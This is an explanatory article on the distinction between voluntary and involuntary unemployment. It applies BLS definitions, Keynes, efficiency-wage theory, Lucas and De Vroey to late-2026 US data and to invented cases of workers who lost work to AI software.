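# Voluntary and involuntary unemployment, and which AI job losses workers did not choose

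## Unemployment, job loss and the question AI raises

People are unemployed when they have no paid work, are looking for some and are free to start. Economists commonly divide unemployment into voluntary and involuntary. People in voluntary unemployment are without work because they will not accept the pay or conditions on offer. People in involuntary unemployment are without work although they would take a job at the going wage, meaning the pay that people now employed in comparable work receive. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about where to draw the line between the two, and about whether there is a line at all.

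Artificial intelligence has added new cases to the dispute over which unemployment is voluntary. Employers now use software for much of the work that claims offices, call centres, translators and junior programmers used to do. Some workers are laid off, some take buyouts, some quit when the pay drops, and some are never hired. It is often hard to tell which of them lost work they would have kept and which chose to stop. The distinction can affect who receives benefits. In the United States, for example, unemployment insurance generally goes to people who lost a job through no fault of their own, and a worker who quits usually has to show good cause to get it.

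### Who counts as unemployed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the monthly unemployment figures, gives the official American definition in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Each month interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each person aged 16 or over did in one particular week. They ask about work done, steps taken to find work and readiness to start, but never whether someone is unemployed. A computer program then sorts people by their answers.

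A person who does any paid work during the week, even a few hours, counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job that week, taken at least one active step to find one in the previous four weeks, and been able to start work. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count as unemployed whether or not they look for work. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and the unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of it. Everyone else is outside the labour force and is not counted in the rate.

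Applying for a job or asking a friend about openings counts as an active step to find work, but reading job advertisements or attending a training course does not. So a worker who loses a job to software and spends the next four months retraining, without actively looking for work, is not officially unemployed.

In October 2026, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, compared with 7.1 million counted as unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The 6.0 million included 448,000 "discouraged workers", who are available for work and have looked within the past year, but have stopped for reasons such as believing that there is nothing for them in their line of work or that they lack the training. The bureau records what they did and the reason they gave, but does not judge whether they stopped by choice.

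### Losing a job and being out of work

A separation is any ending of a job, whether by quit, layoff, dismissal, retirement or the end of a contract. A quit is a separation that the worker initiates. A layoff is one that the employer initiates for reasons other than the worker's conduct, unlike a dismissal for stealing, for example.

A separation happens on a day, but the time out of work that follows can last for weeks or months, and one may be voluntary when the other is not. A 61-year-old man whose plant closes loses his job against his will, but if he has savings and a paid-off house, he may choose after a month not to work again. A woman who quits to follow her husband to another city, then applies for forty jobs there and gets none, chose to leave her job but did not choose to be unemployed. The bureau counts her as unemployed, along with people looking for a first job, who have had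 no separation at all. In October 2026, about 3.2 million people, fewer than half of the unemployed, had lost a job or come to the end of a temporary one.

How long someone stays unemployed depends partly on their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept for a job. People with high reservation wages turn down offers that others would take, and are usually out of work for longer. This makes their unemployment look at least partly voluntary. But people consider rent, debts and previous earnings when they set their reservation wages, and holding out for one's old pay is not obviously the same as preferring not to work.

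Economists also sort unemployment by its cause. Frictional unemployment is the ordinary gap between jobs while workers and employers find each other, and it exists even in a strong economy. Cyclical unemployment comes from a general lack of spending, as in a recession, and shrinks when spending recovers. Structural unemployment comes from a lasting change in which workers or skills employers want, as when a coalfield closes permanently. Job losses due to AI seem at first to be structural, but one person's unemployment can have more than one cause. An insurer, for example, may adopt AI software when business is strong and use it to cut staff in a later downturn.

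### The United States in late 2026

In the national totals, the American economy does not appear to be shedding workers. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, with 6.9 million people unemployed, down from 4.5 percent and 7.8 million a year before, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefit, where layoffs show up first, came to 181,000 in the last week of the month, the lowest figure since 1969, according to Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026). Thanksgiving lowered that number somewhat, but the steadier four-week average was also low, at 194,000. It had mostly moved between about 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022, according to Courtenay Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026). Hiring, however, was weak. Payrolls, the number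 of jobs on employers' books, fell by 6,000, while forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The fall is effectively zero, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly payroll change as statistically significant only when it reaches about 122,000.

Totals like these could hide a fair number of job losses to AI. The labour force is about 170 million people, so if software had put an extra 170,000 out of work and all of them were still looking, the unemployment rate would be a tenth of a percentage point higher. The survey could easily miss that, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates a 90 percent chance that its monthly estimate of the number of unemployed people is within about 300,000 of what a full count would give. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) found only "limited evidence of an impact of AI on the labor market"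 in the November data. That is a fair reading, but many thousands of people could still have lost work to AI. Procter & Gamble and Allstate, for example, alluded to AI when they announced sizeable job cuts that month.

The unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work, much as it does when they find jobs, because they are no longer counted as unemployed. Michael Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed November's fall in the rate to this, since the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month. He added that it had shrunk by a million over the year. If that is right, a low unemployment rate might be concealing the number of people leaving the labour force.

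The yearly figure is probably an artefact, though. The economist Guy Berger (2026) pointed out in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the bureau brings new population estimates into the survey each January without correcting the earlier months, so a comparison across January uses two different population counts. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year. This correction removes the million, but it does not explain why particular people stopped looking for work, which is what matters in the dispute over chosen and unchosen unemployment.

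### Five invented cases

The bureau explains its rules with short fictional cases, such as that of Steve, who lost his job when an aircraft plant closed and has been looking for work at other businesses in town. The five people below and their wages are also invented, but their cases are harder to classify than Steve's.

A claims processor has worked for an insurance company for six years. The company buys software that reads and settles routine claims, and eliminates her job. Her work was good, and she would have stayed.

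A call-centre agent hears that half of his team will lose their jobs once a voice system is running. The company offers a payment to anyone who resigns before then, and he accepts it. His resignation is voluntary in the sense that nobody forced him. But if managers were going to randomly choose whom to dismiss, refusing would have left him with a 50% chance of losing his job anyway, perhaps with less money.

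The translator is self-employed. Her clients now have a machine translate their texts first and want a person only to correct the result, and her rate falls from 12 cents a word to 5. At 2,500 words a day, her income before tax and expenses falls from $300 to $125 a day, and she stops translating. She had no employer to lay her off, and the monthly payroll figures leave out self-employed people. The household survey includes them, but it would count her as unemployed only if she then looked for other work.

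A firm that used to take on trainees every summer gives their tasks to AI this year and never opens the entry-level post. A graduate who would have applied has not lost or left a job there, and he may not know that the post would have existed. If he applies elsewhere without success, he will count as unemployed, but nothing in his survey answers will connect him with that firm or with AI.

A programmer earned $110,000 until her employer laid her off and divided her work among colleagues who use coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. Some months later she turned down a job offer at $60,000, a 45 percent pay cut. Refusing the offer was her choice, although the layoff was not. She still counts as officially unemployed as long as she keeps looking and could start work.

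### Four ways of drawing the line

Economists, statisticians and philosophers differ on what makes unemployment involuntary. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist whose work in the 1930s began the modern argument, held that people are involuntarily unemployed when more spending in the economy would put them back to work at the going wage. The American economist Robert Lucas replied in the 1970s that every unemployed person has had bad luck and is also choosing among the options left, so sorting the unemployed into voluntary and involuntary explains nothing. Government statisticians go by how the last job ended, separating people who quit from people whose employer let them go. Some philosophers hold that a decision is not free if someone made it only because they had no acceptable alternative.

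Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge how the job ended or the unemployment that followed. The claims processor and the programmer lost their jobs in the same way, but only the programmer has since refused one. A rule based on how the job ended will treat them alike, while a rule based on the whole spell of unemployment may not. The agent's case depends on whether signing under threat makes a job loss voluntary. The translator and the graduate raise a more basic question, because neither had a job that an employer could end. It is unclear whether a person can lose work that merely became worthless or never appeared.

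Keynes was writing about slumps, in which jobs come back when spending does. The processor's job may not come back at any level of spending, and it is unclear whether that makes her unemployment more or less involuntary, or whether Keynes's test, which was made for slumps, just describes it badly. This also assumes that software caused the job loss. Workers usually have to rely on their employer's word for that, and the employer may have its own reasons for blaming AI.

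## Keynes's test: would more spending put them back to work at the going wage?

Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that the economics of his day did not allow for people who would work at the going wage but could not find a job. He called that economics "classical", a term he extended to contemporaries, above all Arthur Pigou, whose *Theory of Unemployment* he treated as its fullest statement. Keynes's argument is still the strongest case that some unemployment is involuntary, and it starts from the kinds of unemployment that classical theory did allow for.

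### Frictional and voluntary unemployment

Keynes reduced the classical theory to two postulates. The first, which describes the demand for labour, is that the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the value employers would lose if they employed one person fewer. This is because employers go on hiring as long as the next person adds more than she costs. The second, which describes the supply, is that the wage is just enough to compensate the last person hired for the "disutility" of work, by which Keynes meant every reason a person might have for turning down a job below a certain pay. If both postulates hold, everyone willing to work at the going wage has a job, or soon will.

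More spending would still leave some people out of work. A few would be frictionally unemployed, and Keynes included in this group people with a specialised skill that employers happened not to need that month. The rest would be voluntarily unemployed, because of a "refusal or inability" to accept pay equal to their marginal product. The causes Keynes listed include legislation, social customs, collective bargaining, "slow response to change" and "mere human obstinacy".

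The word "inability" makes Keynes's class of voluntary unemployment very wide. Suppose a dishwasher's work is worth $9 an hour to any restaurant in town and the legal minimum wage is $12. She would take $9, but no restaurant may offer it, so she is voluntarily unemployed by Keynes's definition. So is a union member who would privately work for less than the union rate. Edward Amadeo (1986) warns in *On Money Wages* that calling such cases involuntary because the individual did not make the rule misreads Keynes. "Slow response to change" would probably cover the programmer who turned down $60,000, if her work is now worth that. Employers would hire the people in this class at a wage equal to the value of their work, but something, not necessarily their own decision, stops them from accepting it. Keynes's label "voluntary" therefore gives very little information about who is to blame.

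### The definition, clause by clause

Keynes wanted a third category, for people whom neither label fits. He did not count people who work eight hours when they could manage ten as unemployed for the other two, or workers who together withdraw their labour because the pay is too low as involuntarily unemployed. He defined involuntary unemployment by what would happen if the prices of the goods workers buy rose slightly while money wages stayed the same. People are involuntarily unemployed if the number willing to work at the current money wage and the number employers want at that wage would then both be greater than the number now in work.

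As Ferguson (2013) points out in *Lectures on John Maynard Keynes' General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, counting the people who want jobs at the going wage would not be enough to identify involuntary unemployment. Willing workers also outnumber jobs when a union holds pay too high, and Keynes calls that unemployment voluntary. The small price rise in his first clause separates the two kinds because they respond to it differently. It cuts everyone's real wage, meaning what the money wage will buy, by the same proportion at the same time. If people were out of work because workers insisted on a certain real wage, workers would now insist on more money, and nobody would gain a job.

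The second clause, about supply, checks this. Even though the pay buys less, more people must still be willing to work than already have jobs. The third clause, about demand, requires that employers want the extra people because the higher price makes their output worth the wage. Someone who is willing to work but would not be hired after the price rise does not meet the definition.

### A slump in numbers

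In an invented economy that makes only baskets of groceries, everyone earns $100 a day and a basket costs $10, so a day's pay buys ten baskets. A thousand people would work for that, but employers have only enough orders for 900. The 900th worker adds ten baskets a day to output, and each one after that adds 0.004 baskets less than the one before. This follows Keynes, who assumed that extra workers on the same equipment add less and less. His example was a harvest in which the last man adds a bushel a day and the next would add only nine-tenths of one. About ten people drop out of the workforce for every 0.4-basket fall in what a day's pay buys.

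Now spending rises and pulls the price of a basket up, while the money wage stays at $100.

| Price of a basket | Baskets that $100 buys | Workers employers want | People willing to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 10.00 | 900 | 1,000 |
| $10.20 | 9.80 | 949 | 995 |
| $10.38 | 9.63 | 991 | 991 |
| $10.60 | 9.43 | 1,041 | 986 |

After a 2 percent price rise, the number of workers employers want and the number of people willing to work are both well above 900, so the economy has involuntary unemployment in Keynes's sense. This remains true until about 991 people have jobs. At that point, a further price rise would make employers want more workers, but fewer than 991 people would be willing to work, so the supply clause fails. Keynes called this state full employment, although nine of the original thousand are no longer willing to work.

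If a union rather than a slump caused the unemployment, the first row could still show 900 people at work for $100 a day and 100 idle. But if the union will not let its members work for less than ten baskets a day, it demands $102 when the price of a basket reaches $10.20. Hardly anyone is then available at $100, and employers have no reason to hire. By Keynes's definition the 100 idle people are now voluntarily unemployed, though they may be just as desperate as they were in the slump.

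### Why a pay cut is not the answer

A classical economist would reply that the 100 should offer to work for less. One of them could get a job that way, by undercutting somebody else, but Keynes objected that this would not work for everyone at once. Workers bargain only over money wages. If all money wages fell by 2 percent, to $98, employers' costs would also fall, competition would push the price of a basket down towards $9.80, and a day's pay would still buy about ten baskets. Employers would have no more reason to hire than before.

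Keynes admitted that the full effects of a wage cut were more complicated. Amadeo's account of the later chapter on wage cuts lists several, some of them opposing. A cut shifts income from wage earners to people who spend less of their income, which reduces sales. Employers may put off investing if they expect wages to fall further, or invest sooner if they think wages have reached bottom. Lower wages and prices also let the existing stock of money buy more, which may lower interest rates. Keynes thought that anyone who believed the economy would right itself had to rely mainly on this last effect.

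Keynes also pointed out that employment swings widely with no visible change in what workers demand or how much they can produce. He thought it implausible to blame American unemployment in 1932 on stubborn workers, remarking that "Labour is not more truculent in the depression than in the boom". Workers do resist cuts in money wages more than they resist rising prices, and critics later accused Keynes of assuming that workers cannot tell money from what it buys. Ferguson rejects that reading, because a wage cut usually affects one group, which then falls behind everyone else, while a price rise affects everyone. Ferguson thinks Keynes had in mind the British coal miners of 1925 and 1926. Mine owners asked them to take less pay after Britain returned to the gold standard at a rate that priced its coal out of foreign markets, and the miners saw this as an attack on them in particular.

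### The second definition: jobs that respond to spending

In his third chapter, Keynes argues that the number of jobs is set not by wage bargains but by "effective demand", the sales that employers expect and hire for. When incomes rise, people spend only part of the increase, and investment has to fill the gap. Suppose that households always spend 80 percent of their income, and that with everyone at work they would earn $10 million a week. They would buy $8 million worth of goods, and firms could sell the rest only if investment in buildings, machines and inventories came to $2 million a week. If investment is only $1.5 million, firms are left with unsold goods. They cut output and jobs until weekly income falls to $7.5 million, where households save exactly the $1.5 million that firms invest. The economy can stay there indefinitely, because no employer would gain by hiring more workers.

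This gave Keynes another criterion, which he regarded as equivalent. An economy is at full employment when more spending no longer creates more jobs. As long as more spending still creates jobs, some unemployment is involuntary. This version is simpler, and it is what people usually mean by Keynesian unemployment.

Keynes's two tests can give different answers, as Sawyer and Spencer explain in *On the definition of involuntary unemployment* (2008). In some industries unit costs fall as output grows, so extra spending can raise employment and real wages together. Studies at the end of the 1930s suggested that this happens, and Keynes took them seriously. Unemployment of this kind passes the third-chapter test but not the second-chapter one, which relies on the real wage falling. The third-chapter test has a different problem when workplaces are scarce. If every usable machine and desk is taken,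 extra spending creates no jobs, so the test would count the economy as fully employed even with thousands of willing people out of work. Sawyer and Spencer conclude that Keynes gave tests for involuntary unemployment that are valid in certain kinds of economy, but never quite defined it. Their objection matters wherever people lack suitable jobs for some reason other than weak spending, as they may when software has taken over the work.

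### A test for the whole economy

Both versions are about total employment. Keynes measured the total by weighting each hour of work by its pay, so an hour at double the ordinary rate counts as two hours. If translators lose work and hospitals hire an equal amount of nursing by this measure, the total does not change. An unemployed translator in an otherwise fully employed economy would not be involuntarily unemployed in Keynes's sense, no matter how many agencies had turned her down. He would have called her unemployment frictional, or voluntary if she was slow to change trades.

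The test also cannot identify which individuals are involuntarily unemployed. In the slump above, more spending would create 91 jobs for 100 unemployed people, but the test doesn't show who would get them. Sawyer and Spencer compare this with a popular match at a ground of fixed size. Those who book early or push hardest get in, so it can look as though the others chose to stay outside, but the same number would be left out if everybody pushed harder. An unemployed man who sends out five applications a week when he could send twenty has perhaps made some choice about his own chances of getting a job, but not about how many people are left without one.

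### Why willing workers do not bid wages down

Keynes's argument about wage cuts concerned the economy as a whole. It did not explain why a single firm would not hire a capable outsider who would do the job for less, or cut the pay of its current workers. The best-known answer comes from Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. It is one of the efficiency-wage theories, in which employers gain by paying more than they need to.

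In their model, all workers are equally able and all dislike effort. Employers fire anyone they catch slacking, but they cannot watch everyone all the time. If there were no unemployment, a fired worker could immediately find another job at the same pay, so nobody would fear being fired and everybody would slack. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others, so that its workers have something to lose. Because all firms do this, wages rise and firms hire fewer people. In the end, the risk of unemployment makes workers afraid to lose their jobs.

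The lowest wage at which people will work properly is

w = e + z + (e/q)(b/u + r)

Here w is the yearly wage, e is the money value a worker puts on a year's effort, and z is the benefit an unemployed person receives. The chance per year that the employer catches a slacker is q, and the chance per year that a job ends for an unrelated reason, such as a move to another city, is b. The unemployment rate is u, and r is the rate at which workers discount the future, much like an interest rate.

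The formula takes three steps. First, a slacker saves e a year but runs a yearly risk q of losing the job rent, the amount by which a job is better for its holder than the next best option. Workers will make the effort only if q times the rent is at least e, so the rent must be at least e/q. Second, pay must be high enough to produce that rent. A jobholder is better off than an unemployed person by w − e − z a year. That advantage ends if she loses the job, which happens at rate b, or if the unemployed person finds one, which happens at rate a. Workers also discount it at r, so w − e − z must equal the rent times (a + b + r). Third, when unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them, so a + b equals b/u.

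In an invented example, with money in thousands of dollars a year, e = 10, q = 0.5, b = 0.1, r = 0.05 and there is no unemployment benefit. The rent must be 10/0.5, or 20. At 5 percent unemployment, finding work takes about six months and the required wage is 10 + 20 × (2 + 0.05) = 51. At 10 percent, finding work takes about thirteen months, so employers can secure the same effort for a wage of only 10 + 20 × (1 + 0.05) = 31. At 2 percent the required wage is 111, and it rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero. The economy settles where the required wage equals what the last worker hired is worth to a firm. If that worker is worth $31,000 when unemployment is 10 percent, unemployment stays at that level.

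An unemployed woman in this economy would do honest work for $29,000, which would leave her about $7,000 better off over her lifetime than staying in the queue. But at that pay, she would be about $17,000 better off if she took the job and slacked until someone noticed. The employer can work this out, so it turns her down. Shapiro and Stiglitz write that the unemployed "cannot make a credible promise not to shirk". She could offer a deposit that she forfeits if the employer catches her slacking, but many people don't have the money, and the employer could keep it by falsely accusing her. A firm that cares about its reputation would hesitate to do this, but applicants seldom know how fairly it has treated workers in the past.

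This gives economists a second meaning of "involuntary", which applies to individuals. Shapiro and Stiglitz call people involuntarily unemployed if they would work for less than equally skilled employed people earn but get no offers. In their model, the employed and the unemployed differ only in luck, but the employed are better off by the whole job rent, which is $20,000 in the example.

They also conclude that a higher benefit raises unemployment even if no one becomes pickier or looks less hard for work, because losing a job becomes less frightening. If the benefit rises from nothing to $5,000, the required wage at 10 percent unemployment goes up from $31,000 to $36,000, and firms hire fewer people. So a rise in unemployment alongside a rise in the benefit does not by itself show that the extra unemployed are choosing to live on the benefit.

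### How large job rents are

*Counting the cost of job loss*, from the online textbook CORE Econ, calculates the job rent of an invented employee called Maria. She earns $12 an hour for 35 hours a week, and the effort costs her the equivalent of $2 an hour, so the job is worth $10 an hour to her. Without it, she would have the equivalent of $6 an hour for 44 weeks, and then a job worth $9 an hour to her. Over three years, her present job is worth $54,600 and the alternative $44,520. Her job rent is the difference, $10,080, or $1.85 for each hour of work. She would do the same work for anything above about $10.15 an hour.

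Real job rents also include workplace friends, the respect that goes with having a job and, in some countries, health insurance. They are hard to measure because people who lose jobs one at a time often differ from people who keep them. Mass layoffs reduce this problem, since nearly everyone loses their job. CORE Econ's *Employment rents* reports a study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan of experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in 1982. In 2014 dollars, they had earned $50,000 on average in 1979, and even those who found new work within three months earned only about $35,000. Four years later they were still earning $13,300 a year less than similar workers whose firms had not laid people off.

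This is good evidence that people lose something valuable when they lose a job, but weaker evidence for the no-shirking model. Part of the loss probably came from skills that were useful only at the old firm, and work was hard to find in Pennsylvania in 1982. Shapiro and Stiglitz did not claim that their mechanism was the main source of unemployment, and they expected it to matter most in lower-paid manual jobs. It probably matters less for a programmer, who already has a reason to work hard because her next employer will ask about her work at the last one.

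### What Keynes left unproved

The historian of economics Michel De Vroey (1997), in *Involuntary unemployment*, accepts that Keynes defined the concept well, but finds "no solid explanation" in the *General Theory* of how such unemployment could exist. In De Vroey's reading, Keynes showed that spending could fall short and assumed this amounted to involuntary unemployment, without showing why a person willing to work for less than the going wage fails to get hired. Keynes promised to drop his working assumption that money wages are fixed. But De Vroey (2005), in *Involuntary Unemployment*, argues that Keynes only compared a wage fixed at one level with a wage fixed at a lower one, and never considered a wage that employers and workers settle freely.

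Efficiency-wage theory offers a reply to this criticism. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, every firm is free to cut its wage, but none gains by doing so. De Vroey agrees that they succeeded, several decades late, in demonstrating involuntary unemployment, but calls this something of a "Pyrrhic victory". Keynes also wanted to show that more spending was the cure. In the shirking model, unemployment keeps people working, and if extra spending cut it from 10 percent to 5, firms would have to pay workers $51,000 instead of $31,000 to keep them from slacking. A person can therefore be involuntarily unemployed in the modern sense but not in Keynes's, because more spending would not keep her in a job at the going wage.

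De Vroey has a further reservation about models of this type, in which chance decides who gets the jobs and everyone was right to enter the draw. The losers envy the winners, but each has done the best she could with the options she had. De Vroey thinks Keynes meant something stronger, that the market prevents a person from carrying out a reasonable plan to work. No model he examined achieves everything Keynes wanted. He attributes this to the simplified way economists describe trading, not to unchosen unemployment being unreal. Lucas concluded from the same difficulties that economists should give up the concept.

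## Lucas's objection: every unemployed person is both unlucky and choosing

Robert Lucas argued in a short essay, *Unemployment Policy* (1978), that economists had wasted forty years on Keynes's distinction between voluntary and involuntary unemployment. *Lucas on Involuntary Unemployment* (De Vroey, 2003) examines the essay claim by claim.

Lucas saw "an involuntary element in all unemployment", since nobody prefers bad luck to good, and also a voluntary element, since people can always take the best job available, "however miserable" it is. The claims processor whose insurer bought software did not choose to lose a good job. In Lucas's terms she has suffered a capital loss, much as if her house had fallen in value. But she could probably be delivering parcels by next week, and she is looking for something better instead. Similarly, employers could fill any vacancy at once with whoever turned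 up, but they usually wait for someone suitable.

If every unemployed person is both voluntarily and involuntarily unemployed, nobody can sort the unemployed into those two groups. Lucas agreed that the ordinary unemployment of good years and the extra unemployment of a slump need different explanations. But he thought they had different causes, not that they involved different kinds of people. He compared the causes to the motives for holding money. Economists distinguish money people keep for shopping from money they keep for emergencies, but no one can say which banknotes in a wallet are for which purpose.

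Lucas also objected to the phrase "the existing money wage", on which Keynes's test relies. He asked what that wage could be for someone without a job, if not what somebody will pay for her work. On that reading, anyone who turns down the best offer available is refusing to work at her wage. Lucas concluded that involuntary unemployment was an idea Keynes had introduced to help explain something real, the large swings in total unemployment, and was not itself a fact for economists to explain. They could drop the idea, he argued, if it did not help.

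He returned to the subject in *Models of Business Cycles* (1987), in a passage quoted in *Robert Lucas on the voluntary and involuntary unemployment distinction*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It. Lucas conceded that separations usually look like one-sided decisions, in which a worker quits or an employer lays her off without the two openly negotiating over pay. He admitted that this was hard to explain with models in which wages adjust until every willing worker has a job. But he thought the more important puzzle was why people who lose jobs spend time unemployed when temporary work is "readily available in any economy". He reasoned that explaining why a man has no job at company X does not explain why he is unemployed, because most people with jobs don't work at company X either.

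Lucas's argument is a good one about how long people stay unemployed, but not about how they lost their jobs. Whether the processor chose to leave her insurer depends on what happened at company X. Lucas wanted to explain total national unemployment, so he did not need to determine who ended each job, but an official deciding a claim for unemployment benefit does.

### De Vroey's reply

De Vroey conceded that Keynes should not have divided the unemployed into types. In the simple model Keynes was arguing against, people who want work at the going wage may or may not find it. Those who prefer not to work at that wage are choosing leisure, and "voluntary unemployment" is a misleading name for that choice.

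De Vroey also agrees that every case of unemployment mixes bad luck and choice, but he thinks this proves less than Lucas supposed. If a person chooses everything that follows from his choices, a thief is in prison voluntarily, because he knew the odds of getting caught, and a heavy smoker with lung cancer is voluntarily ill. De Vroey thinks we have to decide how much foresight to expect of people, which he calls placing a "responsibility boundary". His example is a highly skilled older man whose firm goes bankrupt in a declining industry. His age makes it hard to get less skilled work, and he cannot start a business or emigrate. Perhaps he could have seen years earlier that the firm was weak, and left. Whether his unemployment counts as voluntary depends on whether we expect that much foresight of him. A translator who trained fifteen years ago and loses work to AI is in much the same position.

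The argument also works against Lucas. If every unemployed person is both unlucky and choosing, nobody's unemployment is wholly voluntary, yet Lucas's own models treat all of it as chosen. Lucas and Thomas Sargent argued in 1979 that economists should always assume that people act in their own interest and that markets clear, so that everyone who wants work at the going wage finds it. De Vroey replies that the second assumption does not follow from the first. A person can make a sensible plan and be unable to carry it out, because it depends on what other people do. The 100 idle people in the grocery economy sensibly planned to work for $100 a day, but employers had no orders for them to fill. A model that assumes markets clear cannot include such people.

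Lucas claims that an unemployed person always has alternatives. De Vroey replies that a person has none when four conditions all hold. Jobs must be scarce even in the unskilled labour market. The person must depend on wages, with no other income and no means to become self-employed. Begging and similar activities must not count as self-employment. And the person must really be looking for work, not pretending to in order to draw benefits. Someone in this position is unemployed involuntarily, so involuntary unemployment is at least possible.

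These conditions are so strict that an accountant who cannot find accounting work and refuses to drive a cab counts as voluntarily unemployed. The processor, the programmer and the translator do too, as long as warehouses and restaurants are hiring. De Vroey considers it good news when voluntary unemployment replaces involuntary unemployment, because more people then have something to fall back on, so he doesn't mean the label as a reproach. But for skilled workers in ordinary times, his test leads to almost the same conclusion as Lucas's argument.

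### Glasner's traffic jam

The economist David Glasner was less conciliatory. In *On the Labor Supply Function*, a post on his blog Uneasy Money, he applied Lucas's argument to a driver stuck in traffic on an expressway. The driver did not volunteer to waste his time, but he could leave at the next exit, so by that reasoning every traffic jam has an involuntary element and a voluntary one. In an earlier post, *Involuntary Unemployment, the Mind-Body Problem, and Rubbernecking*, Glasner asked whether Lucas would really see no difference between driving slowly by choice and driving slowly because the road is full. Glasner thinks that offering to work for less does not help a worker in a slump, just as pressing the accelerator does not help a driver in a jam.

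He supports this with a calculation about a firm whose cost of making one more unit is half its price. If demand fell so far that the firm would cut output by a third, its cost per unit would have to fall by two-thirds for it to keep all its workers.

The numbers in this example are invented to fit his case. Thirty workers each make one cabinet a day for $300, and labour is the firm's only cost. The firm sells 30 cabinets a day at $600 each, and every extra cabinet lowers the price of all of them by $10. In the slump, customers will pay $200 less per cabinet, however many the firm sells. If the firm still makes 30, they sell for $400 each and it earns $3,000 a day after wages. If it makes 20, they sell for $500 each and it earns $4,000, so it lays off ten people. It would keep all 30 only if the daily wage fell to about $100.

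Glasner goes further and claims that one worker's offer to take less pay "accomplishes nothing", but his own assumptions do not support this. With 20 people at work, a 21st would add $290 a day to sales, so the firm should accept an offer to work for $280 if it can pay one person less than the others. The next person would add less, and the tenth extra person would add only $110. Glasner is right that modest pay cuts cannot save all ten jobs, but they could save one or two.

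He also answers Lucas's question about what the existing money wage is. It is the wage the worker earned before she lost her job, which colleagues who kept theirs still earn. This works well for a factory that lays off a third of its staff, but less well for an insurer that has closed its whole claims department, since nobody there earns the old wage any more. Glasner writes that losing a job because demand has fallen is "a much different situation" from losing it to a new technology that the worker lacks the skills for, where she could stay only by accepting a lower-paid post. For the claims processor, it therefore matters whether there was any lower wage at which both she and the insurer would have wanted her to stay.

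### Jobs that no wage would save

Many labour economists assume that workers and employers would find such a wage if it existed. Robert Barro reasoned in 1977 that if the two can freely agree on payments to each other, they will keep a job going as long as it is worth more to them together than their alternatives. A separation is efficient if no pay agreement could have kept the job worthwhile for both sides, and on this view all separations are efficient.

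McLaughlin (1991), in *A Theory of Quits and Layoffs with Efficient Turnover*, used this idea to explain why people still distinguish quits from layoffs. If a worker asks for a rise to match an outside offer and the employer refuses, she quits. If the employer asks her to take a pay cut and she refuses, she is laid off. In both cases the job was no longer worth keeping, and the label depends only on which side refused a change in pay.

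Suppose a claims processor's work is worth $30 an hour to her employer, who pays her $28. Her best alternative, whether another job or time at home, is worth $20 an hour to her. The table shows what could happen next.

| Event | Worth of her work | Worth of her best alternative | Wages both would accept | Efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $30 | $20 | $20 to $30 | She stays |
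| Software does the work for $24 | $24 | $20 | $20 to $24 | She stays for less |
| Software does the work for $18 | $18 | $20 | None | The job ends |
| A rival offers her $32 | $30 | $32 | None | The job ends |

If software can do a worker's job for $18 an hour, her employer will not pay her more than that. If she will not work for less than $20, she ends up out of the job whether her manager dismisses her or cuts her pay to $18 and she quits. If software lowers the value of her work only to $24, a wage of $22 would leave her and her employer each $2 an hour better off than parting. If the employer lays her off instead, they lose a combined $4 an hour, or about $8,000 a year, and nobody else gains it.

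An efficient separation can still harm the worker. In the $18 case, the processor loses $8 an hour, or $16,000 a year, when her job ends. The separation is efficient, whether or not she wanted to leave, because keeping her at $28 would cost the employer more, $10 an hour.

The result also depends on what other jobs she could get. Software that does her work for $18 at one insurer can do it at others, so the best job she could get elsewhere may now be worth only $15 to her. Then a wage of $16 or $17 would keep her in her old job. As AI spreads through an occupation, pay cuts may be able to save more jobs, though they would be worse jobs.

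Workers and employers may fail to agree on such a wage for good reasons. The processor cannot see whether her work is now worth $24 or still $30, and if the employer could cut her pay just by claiming $24, it would be tempted to do so whether or not the claim was true. Hall and Lazear (1984), in *The Excess Sensitivity of Layoffs and Quits to Demand*, concluded that a wage fixed in advance is often the best arrangement available in such circumstances, even though it ends some jobs that both sides would have gained by keeping. A more recent paper, *A Theory of Labor Markets with Inefficient Turnover*, also assumes rigid wages. In its model, a worker quits when her pay falls too far below her productivity, and an employer lays her off when her pay rises too far above it. These are the one-sided decisions that Lucas noticed in 1987, and they make the difference between a quit and a layoff matter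 again.

### A test from Austria

It is hard to test whether separations are efficient, because nobody can observe what a job was worth to both sides. Jäger, Schoefer and Zweimüller (2022), in *Marginal Jobs and Job Surplus*, used an Austrian programme to address this problem. In 1988 the government offered up to 209 weeks of unemployment benefit to workers in certain steel-making regions who were aged 50 or over and had long work records. Workers of the same age elsewhere could get 30 weeks, and later 52. The extension was worth about 71 percent of a year's pay, and people who quit could claim it after a four-week wait. The government abruptly ended the programme in August 1993.

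While the programme lasted, being out of work was a much better option for the people it covered, so jobs that were barely worth keeping should have ended. Jäger and colleagues followed men who had jobs outside the steel industry in 1988. They compared the eligible men with men of the same age in other regions, and with slightly younger men in both places. By 1993, 51.7 percent of the eligible men had left their 1988 employer. The comparison groups suggest that 40.8 percent would have left without the programme. The longer benefit would therefore have ended almost one in five (18.5 percent) of the jobs that survived in the other regions.

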